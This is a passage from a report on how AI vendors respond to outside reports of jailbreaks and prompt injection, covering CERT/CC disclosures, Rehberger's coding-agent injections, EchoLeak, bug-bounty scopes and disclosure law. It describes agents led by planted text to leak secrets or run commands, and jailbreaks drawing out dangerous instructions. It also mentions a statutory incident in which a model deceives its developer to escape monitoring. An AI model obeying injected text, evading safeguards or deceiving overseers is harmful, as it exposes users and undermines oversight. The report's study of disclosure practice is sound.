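Piao and colleagues also compared the problems vendors accept reports about with the problems that occur. They linked 320 of 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Academic priorities were closer to the vendors'. More than half of 359 papers from four leading security conferences dealt with attacks on the model itself, such as stealing it or corrupting its training data.

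The mismatch is real but probably smaller than it looks. The database relies heavily on news reports, and a chatbot's false or offensive answer makes a better story than a data leak the vendor quietly fixed. Many of the incidents also needed no private report, because the public could already see the problem.

Vendors seem to have been slow as well. Academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by querying it, in 2016. Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to say they accepted reports of it, in 2023. Piao and colleagues think vendors reacted faster to prompt injection, but part of their evidence is a note about it that they date to 2020, in the policy of the work-management software company Asana. Willison did not coin the term until September 2022, so either the date is wrong or Asana added the wording later. The study's other dates suggest that vendors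 began to mention prompt injection in about 2023, which is still quick.

A written policy is weak evidence of how a vendor handles reports. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, didn't mention AI in its policy, yet it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose rules only invited researchers could see. Vendors can also do less than their policies promise. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% promise some kind of response time, but finding out how often vendors keep that promise requires cases in which someone sent a report and waited for a reply.

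### Kuszmar, Liddle and the silent vendors

Dave Kuszmar's disclosure of a ChatGPT jailbreak went fairly well for him. CERT/CC reproduced the flaw and published it in January 2025. In its testing, a safeguard only partly worked, because ChatGPT removed the tester's message as a breach of its usage policies and then answered it anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Kuszmar in a statement that CERT/CC published.

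His next report concerned a jailbreak he called Inception, which worked with almost the same wording on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Another finder, Jacob Liddle, reported a different jailbreak that worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC handled the two reports together and published them on 25 April 2025 as VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

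| Vendor | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Vendor's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

A single embargo is awkward when a flaw affects many companies. Four of the silent vendors had slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days before publication, but X had only 17. Waiting another month for X would have left the other companies' users uninformed for longer. CERT/CC named Copilot among the affected services but did not include Microsoft in its list of vendors.

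CERT/CC printed a reply from only one company, DeepSeek. DeepSeek thanked the finder and said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example were hallucinations, so nothing had leaked. It considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its defences. CERT/CC's table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, but the text above the table includes DeepSeek among the affected services, so the table presumably records the company's own view.

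DeepSeek's point about the leak was reasonable, because a model that invents a system prompt has revealed nothing, and outsiders often can't tell an invented prompt from a real one. But the reply did not address CERT/CC's main concern, that nearly identical wording defeated the safeguards of competing companies, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" and added that their reach made abuse more likely. The low rating is understandable, because neither jailbreak exposed another user's data, but it also gives a busy vendor a reason to leave the report until last.

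The six companies with blanks in the table may still have acted. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had given statements and altered their services, although it printed only DeepSeek's statement. Similarly, the OpenAI entry in its January note records no vendor statement, even though the spokesperson's words appear a few lines above. Some vendors may therefore have answered by another route. The public still can't tell which of them changed anything, or whether the changes worked.

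Kuszmar kept testing, and by July 2026 he had seven jailbreaks, which had drawn out dangerous instructions on subjects from drugs to uranium enrichment. That month he described his findings in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He called for slower deployment, more openness from the companies and large-scale research into the safety of language models.

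*Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, describes a later complaint. It says a researcher told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and the company marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026, he tried one of them again with exactly the same prompts, and it worked. He also complained that Anthropic did not answer his emails. The article doesn't name him, but the jailbreak was Inception and the rest of the story matches Kuszmar's.

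If the finder's own account is accurate, one success is enough to show that the flaw was not resolved in November. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong when it closed the report. The weakness may have come back with a newer model, as Anthropic has replaced its models several times since CERT/CC first wrote to it. However, a vendor can save every prompt that outsiders report and rerun them all before each release. A relapse on identical wording is the easiest kind to catch, and the researcher similarly argued that even a rudimentary blacklist would have caught it.

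### Rehberger's month of coding agents

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had more success with a different kind of flaw. In August 2025 he published almost daily reports on AI coding agents, which write code, run commands and change files for a programmer. *Wrap Up*, the index on his blog Embrace the Red, lists 29 posts covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft's GitHub, Amazon, and smaller companies such as Cursor and Windsurf. In most cases, text planted in something the agent read could make the agent leak a programmer's secrets or run an attacker's commands. He spent $500 on testing one agent, Devin.

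In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how common such flaws still were almost three years after people began discussing them.

Rehberger reported the flaws privately before publishing, and several vendors acted quickly. *39C3*, heise online's report on his talk at a hacker congress that December, gives some of the timings. Within two weeks, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code that could let an attacker steal data from a programmer's computer. Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot in its regular updates that August. Amazon also patched its coding agent.

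Other companies did less. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the paper that came out of the project, describes responses ranging from rapid fixes to "delayed or absent remediation". Rehberger announced in Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) that one aim of the series was to expose vendors that did not respond.

It is hard to tell from this what share of the flaws vendors fixed. Only two of the 29 titles describe a flaw as fixed, both in the agent Amp Code, but the titles for Claude Code and Copilot don't mention fixes that certainly took place. According to heise online, vendors fixed "many" of the flaws. Rehberger also probably got better results than a hobbyist could expect, since he has studied AI security for years and companies knew he would publish.

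Rehberger told his audience that slightly different wording would not get around the vendors' fixes. That is unusual for prompt injection, and it was possible because the companies could change the software around the model. An agent that must ask before running a command is safer whatever text it has read. The model itself remains open to injection, so Rehberger, much like David C, advises companies to put controls outside the model.

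A serious consequence doesn't guarantee a quick repair, though. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa found an attack that made xAI's chatbot Grok send users' chats and other personal information to an outsider. xAI learned of the attack in June 2026, but on 20 August SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data. Vendors' policies accept reports of such leaks most readily, and this one came from a professional, so neither the type of problem nor the person reporting it explains the delay.

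### Why vendors turn reports down

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five said outsiders' results could not be reproduced, and four accepted the risk as low. Two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the problem directly.

The number of reports is also a problem. In 2025 people began asking chatbots to find bugs in software and submitting the results unchecked. According to nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post about software security, these reports flooded bounty programmes, and most took up somebody's time with bugs that nobody could trigger. This evidence is about software in general, but AI vendors are at least as exposed, because anyone with an account can produce a strange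 answer and call it a vulnerability. Newer agents can test a suspected bug before reporting it, which should reduce the share of worthless reports and increase the number of genuine ones.

Duplicate reports are harder to identify for language models than for ordinary programs. If two people report a bug in a program, an engineer can check whether both reports lead to the same lines of code. Two jailbreaks may use different words but exploit the same tendency in the model. CERT/CC gave Kuszmar's and Liddle's findings separate entries within one note, but a vendor could reasonably have counted them as one problem, and the finder has no way to check such a decision.

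The most serious difficulty is the lack of a discrete fix, which OpenAI gave as its reason. Google made a related argument in the words that Piao and colleagues used as their title. A bounty team normally closes a report when an engineer changes some code. Fixing a jailbreak might instead take months of retraining, with no certain result, and the people who do that work may be in another department.

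This argument is good for jailbreaks but much weaker for agents, as Rehberger's cases show. Even for jailbreaks, defences can improve without a complete fix. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes how Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of hostile testing by January 2026 without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrower ones. A collection of outsiders' reports helps with this gradual work by showing engineers which defences are failing. None of these reasons explains leaving a report unanswered. A vendor can tell a finder in two lines that it has read the report and doesn't plan a repair, and the finder can then decide what to do next.

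### When vendors disclose their own flaws

After fixing a vulnerability, the vendor has to decide whether to disclose it. For ordinary software, the vendor usually requests or issues a CVE number, an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The vulnerabilities that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code (CVE-2025-55284) and Microsoft fixed in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) both received one. Both products run partly on the programmer's own computer, so users needed to know which version was safe.

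The vendor of a hosted chatbot can repair it for everybody at once, without customers noticing. The best-known exception to the usual silence about such repairs is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security found that an attacker could extract data from these sources by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers and disclosed the flaw that June as CVE-2025-32711, rated critical. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by the flaw.

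Microsoft published the notice under a policy, adopted in 2024, of issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers need not act. The notice let companies that had used Copilot during those months look for signs of theft, and let companies choosing an assistant see how long the repair had taken. Because the policy covers only critical flaws, Microsoft can fix a lesser one in a hosted product without a public record.

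Jailbreaks usually leave even less of a public record, as the April 2025 case showed. Vendors sometimes have good reason to withhold details, because a precise account of a new filter can help people get around it. But they could publish the date of a repair, the affected products and the success rate before and after it without helping attackers much. When a vendor publishes nothing, the next person to find the flaw can't tell whether it is new, known but not yet repaired, or back after a failed repair.

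American law does little to change this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
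- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves that term for risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars' damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

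A finder's report that a jailbreak works fits none of these. Even a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon would ordinarily become notifiable only once someone had used it to cause catastrophic harm. EchoLeak, which threatened data rather than lives, would not have qualified either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's law. It counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a severe universal jailbreak might have qualified even if nobody had been hurt. The state later amended the act to follow California's approach more closely, so developers are unlikely to have to report an ordinary bypass that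 someone discloses to them.

SB 53 also required the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Individual finders can use it, but only for incidents that meet the same definition, so it doesn't replace a vendor that responds to reports.

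## How have bug-bounty programmes treated jailbreaks?

The law rarely obliges a vendor to act on a jailbreak report, so the outcome depends mostly on the vendor's own programmes. A bounty programme's price list is a good guide to which reports the vendor wants. Most price lists leave out jailbreaks, and the vendors that pay for them mostly do so privately.

### The rule OpenAI set in 2023

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, less than five months after releasing ChatGPT. The programme offered $200 for a minor flaw and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one, and Bugcrowd handled the reports. It did not pay for jailbreaks. Under the rule TechTarget quoted at the time, problems with "the content of model prompts and responses" were out of scope unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service the bounty covered.

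OpenAI's Bugcrowd page excluded model safety problems from its bounties because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. The 2024 version of the page lists examples that would earn no money, such as getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code. Hallucinations were also out of scope, including cases where a model pretends to be a computer and the finder thinks they have run code on it. Above and below this part of the page, OpenAI put a line in capitals telling readers to stop and not skim.

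OpenAI asked people to report jailbreaks through a separate web form, and its researchers used the reports in their work on the model. Reports submitted through the form were not eligible for payment, apart from a narrow exception for academic research.

The bounty attracted many beginners. In The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, said some of them were eager to learn but weren't yet finding critical issues. Bugcrowd steered them towards its training courses. If OpenAI had paid for jailbreaks, these beginners would probably have submitted many, since a jailbreak needs no knowledge of networks or code.

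In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top reward for conventional security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The company kept its existing rule on jailbreaks.

### The Safety Bug Bounty of 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause real harm without meeting its definition of a security vulnerability. OpenAI accepts a prompt injection if an attacker's text can take over a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's browser, and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack has to work at least half the time. The programme also covers:

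- agents that carry out disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale;
- other harmful behaviour by an agent, if the finder can show that the harm is plausible and material;
- leaks of proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning;
- ways around account bans and the checks against automated use.

Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI will not pay for a general bypass of its content rules that has no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as one that produces information anyone could find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw outside its list that offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is close to the reason OpenAI gave in 2023 for excluding jailbreaks. Engineers usually can't fix a model's general susceptibility to manipulative prompts as quickly as they can change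 an agent's permissions.

OpenAI's bug bounty for abuse and safety risks pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the top reward, a finder must report a severe problem that occurs consistently and recommend clear steps for dealing with it. Even then, the amount is at OpenAI's discretion. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI for not explaining which reports it has accepted and why. Without those explanations, outsiders can't easily judge the programme by its decisions.

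### OpenAI's private bounty for biology

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in one area, biological risk, through a series of private campaigns. The first, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), began in July of that year and invited experienced testers to look for a universal jailbreak in ChatGPT Agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a precise test for jailbreaks. A single prompt had to get GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. The first person to find such a prompt would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

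In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 with five questions instead of ten. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaigns into a continuing programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. This addressed some of the Effective Altruism Forum article's objections, which included that the GPT-5.5 bounty covered only one model in one product and ran for about three months. The article's other objections still hold, because finders must apply for admission and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

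The private reward is now more than six times the maximum in the public Safety Bug Bounty, so OpenAI evidently thinks some jailbreaks are worth paying for even though nobody can fix them as they would a website bug.

### Google's reasons, and a buyer of other companies' flaws

Google has explained its exclusion of jailbreaks in the most detail. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), written by two Google staff members, reviews the results after the company's bounty had covered generative AI for just over a year. Google had received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which is roughly 23 changes, or a little over $2,000 in bounties per change.

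The one-in-six rate was similar to the rate across Google's other bounties, so reports about AI were no less useful than reports about ordinary software. But Google excluded jailbreaks at the time, and we can't infer from these figures how a jailbreak bounty would have gone.

Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for the exclusion. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to write rules for deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all could be infeasible. They conceded that jailbreaks do real damage and that the research community kept asking Google to include them. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and spot duplicates.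 Jailbreaks were still out of scope when Google opened its separate AI programme in October 2025.

People whose reports a vendor rejects may be able to sell them elsewhere. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, which pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. 0DIN's *Program Scope* bases payments for flaws in apps on what an attacker could do. A flaw that makes an app disclose data it shouldn't pays $1,000 to $5,000, one that makes it alter data pays $2,500 to $7,500, and one that makes it run commands pays $5,000 to $15,000. The apps covered include Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas browser and the code editor Cursor. If a flaw affects only what a model writes, 0DIN treats it as a jailbreak and handles it under a separate scope for models.

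0DIN pays people who find jailbreaks, but it can't retrain another company's model, so the vendor still has to decide whether to act.

The table compares the main programmes. Security bounties are included where they are the vendor's main paid route for AI flaws.

| Programme | Dates | Scope | Top reward | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Since March 2026 | Hijacked agents, proprietary information, account integrity | $7,500 | Out of scope |
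| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Continuing since July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological risk | $50,000 | Pays, in private |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Since April 2023, new rewards November 2026 | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Out of scope |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Current form since May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers | $35,000 | Pays |
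| Google AI programme | Since October 2025 | Attacks that alter a victim's account or leak data | $20,000 before bonuses | Out of scope |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Since October 2023 | Security flaws, including injections that affect other users | $30,000 | Content issues, with no severity rating |
| Meta bug bounty | Has covered generative AI since 2023 | Security and privacy flaws, including extraction of training data | $300,000, for flaws in its mobile apps | No concrete route as of August 2026 |
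| xAI | As of August 2026 | An email address for model issues | No advertised reward for model issues | No concrete route |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Since 2024 | Flaws in other companies' models and apps | $15,000 | Pays, under a separate scope |

The top rewards are not directly comparable, because Meta's $300,000 is for taking control of a mobile app, not for jailbreaking a chatbot.

### What Anthropic learned by paying

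Anthropic has published the best evidence on what a jailbreak bounty produces. In 2024 it invited selected testers to attack an unreleased defence. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The defence, which became known as Constitutional Classifiers, uses separate models to screen the user's input and the main model's output and block material on forbidden subjects.

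Anthropic later reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours on the private test without finding a universal jailbreak. It then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to get a demonstration version of Claude, protected by the classifiers, to answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on over 300,000 chats. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

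Participants spent an average of about eleven hours each, and the prize money came to about $15 per hour of testing. This was cheap for Anthropic but poorly paid work for the participants, since 335 of the 339 earned nothing.

The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak in a week, while vetted testers had failed to find one over a couple of months. These results are not directly comparable because the two groups attacked different versions of the defence. The earlier prototype refused many harmless requests, and Anthropic relaxed it before the public challenge, which may have made it easier to beat. The challenge still allowed Anthropic to learn about the jailbreak before relying on the defence in a major release.

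Anthropic then went back to inviting participants, announcing a new programme for its Claude Opus 4 model in a 22 May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). It also said it would take reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats that people had seen on social media or other public forums. This is sensible, because people who notice a dangerous jailbreak in circulation often didn't make it themselves.

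Anthropic's model safety bug-bounty programme now runs through HackerOne. The aims listed in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* include testing whether the company's monitoring can detect attacks and giving people one legitimate channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks. The top reward is $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

### Contests, and a British proposal

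Contests are easier to enter than private bounties. The best known is the Arena, run by Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Contestants try to make AI models break their rules in simulated environments, so successful attacks harm nobody.

Gray Swan opened the Arena in September 2024 and relaunched it on 20 October 2026 with a contest in indirect prompt injection (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

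The most successful contestant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for tricking models. That success would be harder to repeat now. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's online community, and he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep members interested. To do that, the new Arena offers practice challenges for beginners and training certificates, and invites the best performers to work on paid tests.

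However, a contest pays only for beating its own scenarios. Someone who has already found a flaw in a live product can't submit it, and may not be able to reproduce it in the simulation.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported programmes in which outsiders report ways around a model's safeguards, with or without a reward. They cited the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic as early examples. Such programmes could help vendors keep their safeguards strong after release and encourage people to report bypasses responsibly. The two bodies also warned that these programmes are no substitute for building good safeguards, and that handling the reports takes staff and time. They did not propose any obligation on vendors.

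### Can a hobbyist get in?

None of the bounties in the table is a good fit for the hobbyist whose email assistant sometimes forwards mail to an outsider, even though the flaw could expose other people's messages. The assistant belongs to a small company, so it isn't on the large vendors' lists of products, and it isn't on 0DIN's list of apps either. Unless the company runs its own bounty, she will probably have to report the flaw without payment.

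Suppose she had instead found a universal jailbreak that draws out dangerous biological information. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires them to have a ChatGPT account already. For GPT-5.5, it said it would invite people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and review new applications. Hobbyists can apply, but someone with no affiliation and no record is unlikely to be accepted. OpenAI doesn't publish an acceptance rate. Anthropic also requires admission for jailbreaks of this kind.

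If OpenAI admits her, the main drawback is confidentiality. The agreements for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 campaigns covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If the jailbreak also worked on Gemini or Grok, it would be safer to warn Google and xAI before signing, if she can do so without breaking another promise.

Public bounties require less confidentiality. OpenAI's 2024 rules required finders to keep a vulnerability confidential until its security team authorised release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of the report. This was a target rather than a deadline, so a finder who wanted the reward had to wait if the team was late. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the security bounty's rules with some additions.

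Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, but its disclosure policy is more permissive. It asks for reasonable notice before publication and pays only if finders allow time for a fix, but Brown and Jaycox write "we buy bugs, not silence" and say that Google doesn't try to control what finders disclose. Google regularly comments on drafts that finders voluntarily share.

Gray Swan similarly gives more access to a smaller group. Anyone can attack models with safeguards in its public Arena, but its private arenas, which sometimes offer models without them, are for vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. For a hobbyist, doing well in the public contest is probably the most realistic way to build the record that the private programmes look for.

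### How OpenAI handled a conventional flaw

A July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, which did not involve manipulating a model, shows how much more smoothly disclosure works for conventional security flaws. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron gained access to several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them to the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they combined a flaw in software behind OpenAI's community forum, which the company Discourse hosts, with a flaw in OpenAI's own sign-in system.

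They submitted their first report through Bugcrowd on the morning of Saturday 25 July. That afternoon they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository, which proved their access without requiring them to read anything sensitive. They added this to the report, messaged friends at OpenAI and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix that night, about 14 hours after the first submission. Discourse had its own fix by Monday and published a notice on Tuesday.

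On 1 September OpenAI paid $6,500 and marked the report resolved. It said that its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not the actions against Discourse. This distinction also matters legally, because a bounty's promise not to take legal action normally covers only testing within its rules.

Hacktron published its account 50 days after its first report. The public therefore knows when OpenAI fixed the flaw, how much it paid and what it thought of the testing. Far less is publicly known about OpenAI's response to the Inception jailbreak.

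The quick response is understandable because the flaw threatened OpenAI's own code, and engineers could identify the broken parts and check the repair by repeating the attack. Hacktron also had personal contacts it could message on a Saturday, which most hobbyists lack.

The payment looks small beside a maximum of $100,000. It equals the top of the ordinary range on OpenAI's 2024 bounty page, though OpenAI may have set the figure some other way. The episode also led to a collaboration. On 6 November OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

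### More reports, and new prices

Hacktron's researchers found the forum flaw with help from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model they asked to inspect the forum's software. They went from discovering the flaw to reaching OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours. Similar tools have also produced the many worthless reports that bounty teams complain about.

Some programmes have shut down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a run of worthless AI-written submissions. Without the bounty, people no longer had a financial reason to send them.

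GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, kept its bounty programme but changed who benefits. Earlier in 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* urged newcomers to build a working demonstration before submitting anything, and said that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. This evidently wasn't enough, because in July The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reported that GitHub would cut its public rewards by at least half at every level of severity.

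| Severity | Public reward from 27 July 2026 | Reward in the invitation-only tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

According to GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), a finder qualifies for the higher tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who qualifies with four medium findings earns $8,000 for them, while an existing member of that tier would earn $30,000 for the same work. GitHub also limits people without a sufficient record on HackerOne to up to four initial reports, citing the volume of low-effort and AI-generated reports as a reason.

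The limit of four reports is enough for someone with a solid conventional bug. It could be harder on people who find AI flaws, because GitHub's staff may fail to reproduce an intermittent prompt injection, and that report would still count towards the four.

OpenAI instead increased its payments for security flaws in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones can still earn a base reward of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days, a period that excluded Hacktron's payment of 1 September.

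GitHub and OpenAI have moved their public bounties in opposite directions, but both now favour people who have already proved themselves. Neither company's changes help a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports, and a new five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to finders in the higher tiers. Both companies are responding to the fact that reports have become easy to write, while a reliable demonstration of a serious flaw is still valuable.

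### Should vendors pay for jailbreaks?

The case for excluding jailbreaks from bounties is strongest for ordinary ones, which are new wordings that make a chatbot break a content rule. If a vendor paid $500 for each, people would use other models to generate them by the thousand. Staff would have to sort out the duplicates, and most of the reports the vendor paid for wouldn't lead to a fix. A bounty for dangerous content would also reward people for getting a model to write it, and some of them would keep copies.

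Much of this argument fails for universal jailbreaks of well-defended models. These are slow to find, even though the supply may be infinite in theory. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people together needed about 3,700 hours to find one. At that rate, a vendor can afford a $50,000 reward. A fixed set of questions also lets the vendor judge success without arguing about severity, and paying only the first winner limits the cost of duplicates. Constitutional Classifiers also make repair easier, because engineers can retrain a separate filter on a new attack without retraining the main model. This is closer to the discrete fix that OpenAI found lacking in 2023.

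However, a vendor needs good defences before it offers bounties for jailbreaks. In the first Arena contest, according to Kahn, contestants broke some open models within minutes and could usually break even the strongest within about a day. A vendor with such a weak model would pay a great deal in bounties and learn little except that the model is easy to break. The British advice to treat bypass programmes as an addition to strong safeguards therefore makes financial sense too.

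If nobody pays, some finders will still report a jailbreak, for credit or out of concern. Others will post it for attention or sell it to a buyer less scrupulous than 0DIN. Nobody has good figures on how many people a reward would divert from posting or selling. Anthropic wants a central legitimate channel, which suggests it thinks enough people would be diverted to justify paying them. The damage from one dangerous universal jailbreak in circulation could far exceed any of these rewards.

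On balance, vendors with serious defences should pay for universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects, as the two leading vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic, already do. The weakness of their programmes is how they admit participants. Selecting people by affiliation and experience will miss people like the lawyer from Melbourne, and a working jailbreak is better evidence of relevant ability than a CV. Both companies could admit applicants who submit redacted evidence of a jailbreak they have found.

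For jailbreaks below that level, paying per report is probably a mistake, but a prize might work. *AI safety bounties*, a 2023 report, suggested open contests where a panel awards prizes by subjective criteria. A vendor could apply this to the reports it already receives and award, say, $50,000 a year in prizes for the ones that helped its researchers most. It would know the cost in advance and could let several people share a prize for similar findings. Nobody would gain by sending a thousand machine-written variations.

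## What do terms of service forbid, and what does a safe harbour change?

A finder who can't get into a private programme usually tests through an ordinary account, whose terms probably forbid the test. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more explicit and bars users from intentionally getting past the guardrails in Anthropic's products, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection", without prior authorisation. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

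Vendors have good reason to write such rules, because a careful tester's messages can look exactly like an attacker's, and a vendor that had to work out the sender's motives first would often act too late. But the rules give the vendor the same powers over both. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to use some of those powers against good-faith testers. Vendors have mostly written these promises with conventional security flaws in mind, so someone who finds a jailbreak has to read them closely to see whether they cover it.

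### Bypassing, reverse engineering and extraction

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit much the same conduct in their consumer contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* took effect on 8 October 2025.

| Subject | OpenAI's consumer terms | Anthropic's consumer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | No bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" |
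| Reverse engineering | No attempts to discover "source code or underlying components" | No reducing the services "to human-readable form" |
| Extraction | No extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically" | No harvesting of data, and no automated access without an API key |
| Suspension | If OpenAI determines that the user broke its rules or could cause harm | If Anthropic believes that the user broke its terms, without notice |
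| Refund after a breach | None, unless the law requires one | None |
| Disputes | Mostly private arbitration | Courts in San Francisco |

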